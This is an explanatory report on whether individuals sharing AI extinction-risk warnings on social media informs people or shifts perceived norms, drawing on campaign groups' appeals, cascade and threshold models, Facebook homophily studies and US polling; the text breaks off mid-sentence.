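# Sharing AI Risk Content on Social Media as an Individual Contribution

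## What sharing AI risk content is meant to achieve

AI risk content consists of articles, videos, posts and memes warning that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophe, including human extinction. People share it by posting or reposting it publicly, or by forwarding it privately to people they know. Several campaign groups ask their supporters to do this, usually as a task that takes a few minutes. They hope it will reach people who have not heard the warning and make worry about AI seem normal. A post's view count is only weak evidence of whether one person's sharing does either.

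The warnings vary in strength. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, in a one-sentence statement quoted in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Many warnings concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, experts warn that nobody knows how to control such a system. The campaign around the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the starkest warning in its *March to Stop Superintelligence*, that if anyone builds superintelligence, "everyone dies, everywhere". Some content is more testimony than argument, such as former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's September 2026 resignation post, which a commentary in Fortune (2026)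 criticized for lacking specific examples.

### Who can see a share

A public post appears under the sharer's own name, and in principle anyone can look it up. In practice, its audience depends on the platform's ranking algorithm, which selects and orders the posts each user sees. Some of the sharer's followers will see the post, and people who don't follow the sharer may see it as recommended content. If the sharer limits posts to friends, only those friends can see them.

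A repost shares someone else's post with the reposter's followers, usually with both names on it. It also lengthens the cascade, the chain of reposts that starts from one original post. A private forward, by message, email or group chat, goes only to the people the sender picks, and nobody else sees it. A meme, which is a picture or short clip with a few words on it, can be shared in any of these ways. Because the message is in the image, people scrolling past can take it in without opening a link.

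Reach, the number of different people who see a post, is easy to confuse with views, which include repeat showings. A friend who scrolls past the same meme three times adds three to the views but only one to the reach.

### What campaign groups ask for, and why

PauseAI, a largely volunteer network that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, lists "Share about AI risk on social media" in *Take action*, next to a request to create articles, videos or memes. Its sign-up page gives "sharing posts" as an example of what someone can do in five minutes; someone with an hour might hand out flyers or write letters. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that also campaigns against superhuman AI, supplies ready-made images. In *Spread the word*, it asks people to put an image on "your wall or feed" or send it directly to particular people, and says this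 takes thirty seconds. ControlAI, a group seeking a ban on superintelligence, gives "inform everyone", including friends and family, as the first step in *How You Can Help*.

They most often cite public ignorance. PauseAI says that few people are aware of AI risks so far. Most people "have no idea" that technology companies are building AIs to replace humans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human*. ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

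Sharing AI risk content is meant to build public pressure on politicians to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to agree on a way to shut down hazardous AI projects, argues in *Take Action* that leaders respond to their constituents, so policymakers will attend to AI when enough of the public demands it. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a path to a treaty in which public awareness leads to public support, which then makes politicians feel responsible. Sharing contributes to the first step, awareness. MIRI concedes that raising awareness "can't save the world on its own" and calls it a precursor to a serious policy response.

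None of these groups presents sharing as the best use of a supporter's time. PauseAI says the "most important thing you can do" is to convince one person in government. In its growth strategy, PauseAI lists social media as one of the places where future members first hear of it, but says movements grow mostly through face-to-face contact. MIRI instead recommends communication that scales, arguing that a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be a better use of time than a private conversation. An ordinary person's post doesn't fit either recommendation well, because it is less personal than a conversation and may not reach many people.

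PauseAI says that few people are aware of the risks, but also that public support is not lacking, because most people already want AI to slow down. These claims are in tension, though they can both be true if people favour slowing down for other reasons, such as jobs, or if they agree without feeling any urgency. In that case, most people already know that AI might be dangerous, and a shared post would have to tell them more specifically that the danger includes extinction and may be close.

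### The reach claim

The reach claim is that sharing informs people who would not otherwise have heard the warning. A given share does this only if someone who does not already know the message sees the post, would not have seen it without that share, and takes in enough of it to learn something new.

These conditions multiply:

people newly informed = reach × fraction who did not know × fraction who would not have heard anyway × fraction who take it in

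Suppose a post reaches 200 people. Half of them have never seen its warning about AI, and 80% of that half would not have seen it elsewhere in the near future. If one in 20 of those people stops to read, the post informs four people (200 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05). These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a post with many views can have little effect, since one factor near zero can cancel out high values for all the others. The hardest factor to observe is the share of people who would not have seen the warning elsewhere. Someone who finds a video through a friend's post might have been recommended the same video the next evening, and no platform statistic records whether that would have happened.

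Being informed is also a weaker result than being persuaded. A reader can understand the warning perfectly well and think it absurd.

### The norm claim

The norm claim is that visible sharing makes concern about AI look common and acceptable, even to people who never open the link. It rests on social psychology's distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what people do or think, such as how many of someone's colleagues worry about an AI catastrophe. An injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of, such as whether those colleagues would think less of a person who brought it up. A perceived norm is a person's belief about either of these, and it may be wrong. Sharing can change the perceived norm without changing anybody's opinion of AI.

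Campaigners state this aim explicitly. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI*, written by a MIRI employee, asks readers to make it "just a bit more normal to take AI seriously", and suggests that worried policymakers may be keeping quiet for fear of sounding "alarmist" or "sci-fi". *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by the PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares a person with an unusual opinion to a fund manager whose bets differ from everyone else's. Clients forgive a manager who loses money when the whole market falls, but they leave one who loses money alone. Voicing a fear of AI is similarly risky when few others do it, so people keep quiet. Once enough serious people have spoken, the risk is shared. Da Rui and Fournes hope for a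 "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

One person's share can contribute to this only if concern about AI risk is more common than people suppose, since otherwise there is no underestimate to correct. Viewers must also notice the share, take it as the sharer's sincere opinion, and treat that opinion as a sign of what a wider group thinks. They must care about that group's approval. Finally, their changed belief about how common concern is must alter what they are willing to say or do.

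*Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) provides a suggestive parallel for the first condition. In two nationally representative American samples, totalling 1,000 people, participants underestimated how many future generations their fellow citizens give moral consideration. Concern for people not yet born is related to concern about extinction, but they are different attitudes, and a gap between actual and perceived concern in one does not establish a gap in the other.

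Sharing doesn't always both inform people and change the perceived norm. A private forward may inform its recipient without affecting the perceived norm outside that conversation. A public post whose link nobody opens informs hardly anyone, but it can still show two hundred acquaintances that someone they know is worried. If nobody replies, however, the post could make the worry look solitary, which is the opposite of what the sharer intended.

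PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes qualify the norm claim themselves. Citing the sociologist Damon Centola, they write that mass exposure alone does not bring people to take a costly or controversial public stance. Such behaviour spreads by complex contagion, which requires contact with several people who have already adopted it, whereas simple contagion requires only one contact. They add that light actions can still spread through weak ties and broad exposure. If they are right, a single share might prompt a repost but would rarely be enough to make a silent friend speak out, though shares from five friends might be.

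### Three doubts

The first doubt is about who sees the posts. People tend to be connected to others who resemble them (homophily), so a person who worries about AI probably has more than the usual number of friends who do too. This weakens the reach claim, because those friends have already heard the warning. It weakens the norm claim less, because a preference cascade would have to start with worried people who keep quiet.

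People who share AI risk content also have little control over who sees it, because platforms' ranking algorithms determine that, and exposure can be extremely uneven. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. A private individual has less reason to count on wide distribution than a professional campaign group like ControlAI.

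Message fatigue is weariness with an issue after repeated exposure, and it appears as boredom, avoidance or resistance. It could make sharing do more harm than good, whereas homophily and ranking can at worst make a share useless. For example, a friend who sees a tenth warning might mute the sharer or dismiss the subject.

### Where Americans hear about AI

The reach claim depends on people learning about AI on social media, and they do. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette. The firm interviewed 2,000 US adults online, and their top sources of information on AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators.

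Bryson Gillette scored survey respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. The best-informed 24% relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news. The 61% with moderate scores and the 15% with low scores relied on social media and traditional news. The 16% who had no clear position on developing superhuman AI got their information primarily from social media. The less informed and the undecided therefore use social media, where sharers post, which is the survey's most encouraging finding for the claim that sharers can reach these people.

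It is weaker support than it looks, though, because "social media" in such a question covers newspapers' accounts, professional video makers and AI companies as well as friends. Friends are also not the obvious authority on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports in its summary that people said they would trust AI researchers and international bodies most for guidance on the subject, and Bryson Gillette found that one in five trusted nobody. A friend who shares a researcher's warning may gain some of the trust people place in the researcher, but the survey did not test that.

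Other polls point the same way on the place of social media, with a caution about the part that friends play.

| Poll of US adults | Finding |
|---|---|
| NORC's *Fact Forward General Adult Population Survey*, June 2024 | 64% get news on social media regularly or occasionally; 31% share it there that often, and 40% never do |
| Pew Research Center (2025), August 2025 | 21% often get news from social media, and 32% sometimes |
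| Pew Research Center's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse*, March 2026 | Main source on federal regulation of technology and media companies: news media 44%, social media 19%, friends, family or acquaintances 4% |
| Gallup, May 2026, in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) | Social media is the most common regular news source |

Of the eleven topics in Pew Research Center's March 2026 poll, technology regulation had the highest share of answers for social media and for "don't get information about this topic" (17%). News coverage has not reached the people in that 17%, but a post from someone they know might. In the NORC figures, a minority of people share content and a much larger group reads it.

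### Kinds of evidence

No single study follows one person's AI warning from posting to a changed mind, so the case has to rest on several kinds of evidence, each covering part of that path. Mathematical models estimate how far a share will spread under stated assumptions, above all about the reproduction number R, the average number of further shares that one share causes. Platform records show how far real posts travel and among whom, but not how they affect the people who see them. Some experiments on effects changed what people saw in their feeds and then measured their opinions. Others tested whether learning what peers think or do changes perceived norms and behaviour. Audience studies record how people respond to AI warnings and to hearing the same message repeatedly.

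The AI warnings that reached mass audiences in 2025 and 2026 show what the most successful content can achieve, but they are a poor guide to the typical post. Studies of sharers examine the effects of posting on the person who posts, and the charge of slacktivism, which is low-effort public support for a cause that does not lead to more demanding help. Cost-effectiveness estimates try to value a single share and are subject to every uncertainty above. Much of the experimental work comes from elections, climate change and public health, where many people had taken sides long before the research began. Opinion on AI catastrophe may be easier to change, or may simply rest on less thought or conviction.

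## What models of spread predict for one person's share

Two kinds of model help estimate what a single share can do. A branching model estimates how many people a message reaches, which bears on the reach claim. A threshold model predicts whether people will act based on how many of their contacts already have, which bears on the norm claim.

### Adding up a cascade

Suppose each share has an audience of *a* people and causes *R* further shares on average, *R* being the reproduction number. The original share produces *a* exposures. The reposts it causes produce another *aR*, the reposts of those reposts produce *aR*², and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, each step is smaller than the one before, and the steps add up to a finite total:

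total exposures = a + aR + aR² + … = a/(1 − R)

With *a* = 100, an *R* of 0.2 gives 125 exposures and an *R* of 0.9 gives 1,000. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the message keeps spreading until few new people are left to reach.

*R* is the size of the audience multiplied by the chance that each viewer passes the message on. With 100 viewers per share, an *R* of 0.2 means that two viewers in a thousand repost, and an *R* of 0.9 means that nine do. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on 253 million Facebook users that randomly hid some of the links their friends had shared. Of the people whose feeds showed a friend's link, 0.191% shared it too, which for an audience of 100 makes *R* about 0.19, close to the 0.2 above. When Facebook hid the link, 0.025% shared it anyway, so about one in eight of the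 reposts would have happened without the friend's post.

At an *R* of 0.2, four fifths of all exposures are in the sharer's own audience. The rest of the chain matters only when *R* is near 1, where small changes in *R* have a large effect. Raising *R* from 0.2 to 0.25 adds eight exposures, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds a thousand.

Marketers have tried hard to get *R* above 1. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, report values from 0.04, for a detergent promotion, to 0.97, for the best of seven adverts on the Huffington Post. They advise companies to buy a large first audience instead of hoping for an epidemic, since even an *R* of 0.5 doubles the starting audience. Most private individuals can't buy a large audience, and doubling an audience of 100 adds only 100 people.

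### Why the average misleads

Few shares get the average result. If 100 people see each post and each has a 0.2% chance of reposting it, 82% of posts get no reposts. Even when *R*, the average number of reposts per post, is 0.9, about 40% of posts get none.

Real cascades are more uneven than this, because some resharers have far larger followings than others. Suppose a thousand people each share an article with 100 followers. Nobody reposts 999 of the shares, but a celebrity reposts the last one to 25,000 people. The average is 125 exposures per share, which is what the formula gives for an *R* of 0.2, though 999 of the thousand sharers got 100. The pattern was milder for the seven Huffington Post adverts, where one drew 74% of all the extra views that Watts and colleagues counted.

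Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) fitted branching models to two collections of tweets in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*. *R* was about 0.46 for tweets on Ireland's 2015 same-sex marriage referendum and 0.90 for tweets containing web links from October 2010. The curve fitted to the referendum data implies that about 80% of retweets led to no further retweet. These results overstate how far a typical tweet spreads, because both collections left out tweets that nobody retweeted, and the collection of links also favoured large cascades.

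They also compared two models of why people retweet. In one, every user is equally likely to pass on a given message. In the other, attention is limited, so a user's chance of passing it on is inversely proportional to the number of accounts they follow. The limited-attention model fitted the data better. Under that model, a friend who follows 1,000 accounts is a tenth as likely to repost a warning about AI as a friend who follows 100.

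### Exposures that find nobody new

The formula counts exposures rather than distinct people reached, and it assumes that no one in a new audience has already seen the post. This assumption is most reasonable early on, and *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) supports branching models for the first stages of Twitter cascades. Homophily makes later audiences overlap, because the people who repost a warning tend to have friends in common.

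A small change to the sum shows the effect. Suppose 80% of the original audience is new to the warning, then 64% of the next audience, and so on, with the new fraction a fifth lower at each step. Writing *u* for 0.8:

people newly exposed = au + aRu² + aR²u³ + … = au/(1 − uR)

With *a* = 100, an *R* of 0.2 now gives 95 new people from 125 exposures, and an *R* of 0.9 gives 286 from 1,000. The larger cascade has eight times the exposures but only three times the new people. The 80% is invented, but whatever the true figure, overlap reduces the number of new people most in long chains, which also have the highest view counts. People who already worry about AI are probably also the most likely to repost a warning, so *R* may be highest in the circles where the fewest people are new to the warning.

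### Why acquaintances carry news further

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), explained how news spreads beyond a circle of friends. The strength of a tie depends on the time two people spend together, how much they feel for and confide in each other, and the favours they exchange. If Ann is close to both Bob and Carol, then Bob and Carol are likely to meet through her and get on, since both resemble her. Close friends therefore tend to know the same people, so a close friendship is hardly ever the only link between two groups, though a tie between acquaintances can be. When people tell a rumour only to close friends, many hear it two or three times, and it is likely to die out within a few cliques.

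A sharer's old classmates and former neighbours therefore matter more to the reach claim than the people they discuss AI with every week. Data from Facebook support the general point. *On Facebook, most ties are weak* (2012) found, in a simulation on the site's network, that deleting weak ties hindered the spread of information more than deleting strong ones. Bakshy and colleagues found that a close friend has more influence than an acquaintance, but that acquaintances account for most of the spread of new information because there are so many more of them.

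In *"The Strength of Weak Ties" Varies Across Viral Channels*, Huang, Yuan and Ji (2024) tracked article sharing by 500,000 users of a very large social media platform for two months. Acquaintances shared more novel articles than close friends did in public posts, as Granovetter would predict, but not in private messages. People choose what to send privately with the recipient in mind, and the articles recipients opened from private messages were, on average, more novel to them than those they opened from public posts. Recipients were less likely to open novel articles in both channels, but in private messages this effect was weaker when they were closer to the sender. For someone who has never read anything about AI risk, an article sent privately by a close friend may therefore be a better introduction than a public post, though it reaches only one person.

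### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied when people will act, and defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. In one example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will riot after one other person has, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The instigator breaks a window, the next person joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody follows.

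The two crowds are so similar that a survey of their attitudes would find no difference. If admitting to a fear of AI works the same way, a single post could lead to a wave of admissions or to none, and an opinion poll would not show why. Chance differences in who joins a crowd can also change the outcome. Granovetter calculated that if each crowd of 100 is drawn at random from a large city with evenly spread thresholds, just over half of the crowds produce one rioter or none. But Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of people, and so easier to predict.

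In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) put thresholds into networks and drew the distinction between simple and complex contagion that the PauseAI organisers rely on. Centola and Macy call a contagion complex when a person needs exposure to more than one source, however many times each source repeats itself. Someone who posts ten warnings exposes friends to the message ten times but still counts as one source.

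They suggest several reasons why people might wait for more than one person to act before joining in. Joining in may be easier or more worthwhile once others have, and emotion can build up in a gathering. A strange claim is more believable from several people, and doing something alone can look deviant. The last two reasons apply most directly to a warning of human extinction.

The need for several sources reverses part of the case for acquaintances. In the simplest of Centola and Macy's networks, people form a ring and each has ties to the two nearest people on either side. A single tie across the ring can carry news to the far side, but if everyone needs two sources before acting, spreading the action that far takes three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. Random ties seldom link any two neighbourhoods that many times. When Centola and Macy replaced too many local ties with random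 ones, complex contagions stopped spreading. A single acquaintance can therefore carry news of a worry about AI to a distant circle, but will rarely be enough to get anyone there to voice it.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) disputes this. Ties to distant groups also speed up complex contagions if people occasionally act with fewer sources than their threshold requires. The disagreement is over how strict thresholds are, which modelling can't settle.

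*Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of the first decade of research, concludes that behaviour that requires sacrifice or is difficult or unfamiliar is likely to need reinforcement to spread. Telling colleagues that AI might kill everyone probably fits that description, but reposting a meme probably doesn't.

Seeing more friends share a link made Facebook users more likely to share it, but by less than a simple count of those friends would suggest. Users were more likely to share a link when more of their friends had shared it, but Bakshy and colleagues found a similar pattern among users whose feeds had hidden those friends' posts, because friends with the same tastes find the same things.

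### When one more sharer is decisive

A threshold model can quantify the effect of one share. Suppose a person has 39 contacts besides the sharer, each with an independent 5% chance of posting a warning about AI. The person will mention the subject in public after seeing a certain number of contacts post about it. The sharer's post is decisive if the other contacts' posts fall exactly one short of that number.

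If the person needs to see only one sharer, the extra share is decisive when none of the 39 others post. The probability of that is 0.95³⁹, or about 0.14. If the person needs to see three, the extra share is decisive when exactly two of the 39 post. There are 741 possible pairs, so the probability is 741 × 0.05² × 0.95³⁷, or about 0.28.

A share is twice as likely to matter to the more cautious person because, on average, about two of the 39 will post. Someone who needs to see one person share has usually seen that already, while someone who needs to see three is often waiting for one more. The need for reinforcement can therefore make an individual share more valuable if sharing is already fairly common.

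The result changes if sharing is clustered. For example, the average stays at 5% if a fifth of people belong to circles where each contact has a 21% chance of posting, and everyone else belongs to circles where that chance is 1%.

| Chance that each other contact posts | One extra share is decisive if the person needs one sharer | One extra share is decisive if the person needs three |
|---|---|---|
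| 5%, the same for everyone | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 21%, inside a worried circle | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 1%, outside it | 0.68 | 0.05 |

People inside the worried circle will see about eight other shares anyway, so one more is almost useless. For someone outside it, the share is very likely to be the only one they see, which is excellent for informing them but will seldom get a cautious person to speak. Homophily puts many of a sharer's contacts inside the circle, so the even 5% case probably overstates the effect of one share.

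Coordination could help with cautious people by giving them several sources for the same warning. If three people each post to a separate group of 50 friends, 150 people see the warning from one source each. If all three post to the same group of 50, only those 50 see it, but each has three sources. A campaign should therefore spread its sharers out if it wants to inform people, and concentrate them if it wants to make people more comfortable voicing a worry.

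This simplified example assumes that the person sees every post and remembers earlier ones, but ranking algorithms hide many posts. The probabilities can't simply be added up across sharers. If a person needs to see three sharers before speaking and sees exactly three, each of the three was decisive, so adding up their effects would count that one person three times.

### Belief by repetition

Sharing may also affect what people believe, even if nobody reads the article. In an information cascade, people who know little about a question take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a chain of acquaintances deciding whether a waste dump is dangerous. Ames says that it is, and Barr, who had doubts, defers to Ames. Cotton would have dismissed the idea but takes it seriously because two people believe it. Eventually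 a whole group of friends agrees, based on hardly more information than Ames had at the start. Each of them has behaved sensibly, since investigating the dump personally would take a lot of work. But a small piece of contrary news can overturn a belief based on so little information.

Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, add a reputational cascade, in which people say what they think others want to hear. The two kinds of cascade reinforce each other. Someone who privately doubts the danger says it is real to avoid seeming callous, and the next person counts them as one more sincere believer.

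The combination is called an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Hearing a claim more often makes it seem more plausible, which leads people to repeat it more. Kuran and Sunstein cite psychological experiments in which repetition alone made statements seem more valid, and conclude that one person repeating a claim can substitute for an endorsement by someone else. Ten posts from one friend might therefore make AI catastrophe seem more likely, even though Centola and Macy would count that friend as a single source.

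In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) applies the idea of cascades to Jacob Coxon's resignation post and points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. The post's enormous audience is therefore not evidence that Coxon was right. Cascades can also suppress alarm. In one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, a prominent columnist calls the worries unjustified and people who are privately alarmed pretend to be calm, so most of society can end up dismissing a grave risk.

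Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to set off such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", a term that fits groups that ask supporters to post about AI. They write that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy about neglected problems, and sometimes do great harm by spreading mistaken fears. They also expect many cascades to stay local, each spreading through one subgroup while others ignore it. A local cascade could convince everyone in a sharer's circle that the whole country is worried about AI.

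### The missing numbers

For AI risk content, the values of *a*, *R* and the thresholds have to come from observation, because the models don't supply them. A view count gives a sharer a rough upper limit on *a*. *R* is harder to estimate because it depends on what strangers do several steps down the chain. Rare successes also dominate the average, so dozens of posts that don't spread reveal little about it. Judging the content in advance doesn't help much either. Watts and colleagues describe a contest in which a roomful of specialists failed to predict which of 60 websites would attract the most views.

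Thresholds are harder still, because people may respond either to the number of contacts who speak up or to the proportion. Silent friends discourage a person from speaking up only if the proportion matters. If the person with 40 contacts needs a quarter of them to post, instead of three, and each contact has a 5% chance of posting, the chance that one extra share is decisive falls from 0.28 to about one in 11,000. The threshold also varies with the action. A friend who will read an article after one share may need several before mentioning it at work.

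## How like-minded a sharer's audience is

Friends tend to be similar in age, education, occupation and location. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) calls this homophily a robust social phenomenon. It makes sharing AI risk content less useful only if friends resemble each other closely and in ways that predict their views on AI. The most complete records of who sees what cover American politics on Facebook, so they are better evidence of how similar friends are than of what friends think about AI.

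### Political views among Facebook friends

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* is the full study by the same three researchers, all Facebook employees at the time. For six months from July 2014, they followed 10.1 million US users who stated their political leaning on their profiles. They scored 226,000 news articles on subjects such as politics and world affairs by the average leaning of the people who shared each one. An article was "cross-cutting" for a liberal if mostly conservatives shared it, and for a conservative if mostly liberals did.

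Among friends who stated a political leaning, 20% of the median liberal's were conservative and 18% of the median conservative's were liberal. For a quarter of users, less than 9% of these friends were on the opposing side, and for another quarter, more than 33% were.

Bakshy and colleagues then measured how much cross-cutting news was left at each step between a friend's share and a reader's click.

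| News articles | Cross-cutting for liberals | Cross-cutting for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by users at random | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the reader's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the reader's feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked by the reader | 20% | 29% |

For liberals, 22 of the 25 points lost between the first row and the last come from who their friends are and what those friends share. One point comes from the ranking algorithm and two from the readers' own clicks. For conservatives, six points come from friends, one from ranking and four from clicks. Friends account for most of the drop in both groups, but roughly a quarter to a third of the news they shared still came from the other side.

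Only 9% of US users stated a leaning, though, and people who announce their politics may choose friends differently from people who don't.

### Friends, Pages and groups

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) avoided that problem by using Facebook's own software to estimate the politics of every active adult user in the United States. The software placed each person on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Friends counted as liberal at 0.4 or below, as conservative at 0.6 or above, and as neutral in between. Pages (public profiles that people follow) and groups each got the average score of their audience.

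In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of the content in their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Most of the rest came from neutral sources. Only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and 23.1% got less than a quarter.

These figures cover everything in the feed, so a cousin's holiday photographs count as like-minded content if the cousin shares the user's politics. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw. The figures therefore show whose posts people see, which is what matters to someone posting about AI risk, a subject many friends may not think of as political.

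Nyhan and colleagues combined friends, Pages and groups in these totals. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues separated them in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), using aggregated data on 208 million US users. The study covered links to political news that people shared more than 100 times between September 2020 and February 2021. Its segregation score runs from 0, if liberals and conservatives see the same news, to 100, if they see entirely different news.

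Segregation was high overall, and far higher for news from Pages and groups than for news from friends. In Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, Lazer explained that people stay friends with those they disagree with but follow Pages and join groups that suit their preferences.

A person's own profile is therefore probably a better place to reach unconvinced people than a Page or group about AI risk, whose members chose the subject. Someone who reposts a campaign's warning from its Page shows it to their own friends, whose views are more mixed than those of the Page's followers. By the same reasoning, a post in a group for neighbours or parents might also reach people with a mix of opinions on AI, but the study measured only political news.

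According to Michigan Public's *New study shows just how Facebook's algorithm shapes conservative and liberal bubbles* (2023), the audiences for political news became dramatically less segregated on 2 October 2020, when the White House announced that President Trump had COVID-19. Lazer cautioned that one such day is not a scientific finding. If very large AI stories have the same effect, sharing one the day it breaks would reach a more mixed audience, but most of those people would hear the story anyway.

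### How much the ranking algorithm adds

González-Bailón and colleagues also concluded that Facebook's ranking increased segregation. Solomon Messing, who had worked on the 2015 study, disputed this in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). The increase appeared when the researchers grouped links by website, but not when they looked at individual pages. Grouping by website treats all YouTube videos as one source, which hides the difference between left-wing and right-wing videos.

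In their reply, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that the overall result hides opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation for links from friends and Pages, and greatly reduced it for links from groups. Messing had called the increases "traces", but González-Bailón and Lazer considered them substantial. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing accepts a small but real increase for friends' links and finds it roughly consistent with the 2015 study, in which ranking reduced the share of cross-cutting content that liberals and conservatives saw by about one percentage point each.

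This evidence suggests that ranking made the audience for a political link slightly more like-minded than the sharer's friend list. All of the evidence predates Facebook's wider use of recommended content. González-Bailón and Lazer mention that change as a reason for more research.

### When only one side shares

A politically sorted network keeps news from people only if its members also share one-sidedly. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) estimated the combined effect of sorting and one-sided sharing in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*. They trained a language model on experts' ratings to score the political slant of about a million articles that large US news outlets published in 2019, then matched the articles to Facebook records. Liberals shared left-leaning articles about three times as often as moderate ones and almost never shared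 right-leaning ones, while conservatives did the opposite.

Braghieri and colleagues imagined a feed containing only what a user's friends share, using the friendship figures from the 2015 study. In that feed, the gap in slant between what liberals and conservatives see would be at least 60% of the actual gap. They call this a back-of-the-envelope benchmark, and it combines friendship data from 2014 with sharing data from 2019.

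The calculated gap depends both on how many friends liberals and conservatives have in common and on how differently they share articles. If both groups shared the same articles equally often, there would be no gap, however few friends they had in common. AI warnings could likewise reach both groups through separate circles of friends, as long as some people in each circle share them, but if mostly liberals share them, many conservatives will see few.

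### Whether concern about AI follows party

In 2023, knowing that an audience shared their politics would have told a sharer almost nothing about how worried it was about AI. In *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the polling firm YouGov reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity that year. By 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, which left liberals 17 points more concerned.

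Democrats and Republicans also differ on questions that don't ask about AI causing extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans, though those risks could include lost jobs or misinformation. When YouGov asked about any technology ending humanity, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, according to *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*.

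By contrast, *What's scaring people about AI?*, written by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports that political views did not predict overall concern about AI in an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans. That measure averaged concern over 16 issues, from deepfakes to job losses, so it could easily hide a political difference over extinction. The sample was also small and came from an online recruitment platform. YouGov asked about extinction directly, so its comparison is the better guide here.

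The growing gap makes the value of a share depend on who posts it. A conservative who shares a warning probably has more unconcerned friends than a liberal does. González-Bailón and colleagues also found many more news sources with almost exclusively conservative audiences than with almost exclusively liberal ones. A warning that spreads mainly among liberals is unlikely to reach those conservative audiences, so a conservative friend's post may be one of the few warnings they see.

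### Age, AI use, work and education

Concern about AI varied more by age than by politics. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 US adult citizens in April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Since friends are often close in age, a young sharer's audience was probably more worried than US adults overall.

Much of that difference wasn't specific to AI. Younger adults were also about twice as likely to worry about human extinction in general (62% against 29%), and the age gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasion. A 25-year-old's friends may therefore say they are concerned about AI without having come across any argument about it. The age gap may have changed since 2023. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (August 2026), McClain and Park reported that young adults' concern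 about AI was still rising and that job losses were a prominent worry.

In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This could partly reflect age, because younger people use AI more. The result suggests that a sharer's most technical friends may not be the hardest to interest, though it doesn't show that using AI makes people worry.

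AI use doesn't follow a simple political pattern either. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026), 71% of very liberal people had used AI, compared with 61% of very conservative people, but the very conservative were more likely to use it regularly (28% against 18%). A sharer's friends could therefore have similar politics but quite different experience with AI.

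Occupation and education seem to matter less. In one YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending humanity, compared with 41% of all Americans. Many people in the technology group have never worked on AI, so this is weak evidence about AI researchers. In the Clearer Thinking survey, neither education nor self-reported knowledge of AI predicted overall concern. Together, all the personal characteristics in that survey's statistical model explained only 8% of the variation between people.

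### From a similar network to an agreeing one

A sharer might reason that friends who are similar in other ways must already agree about AI. The polls make it possible to test this. Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups, one more concerned than the other. The extra concern in a sharer's audience is then

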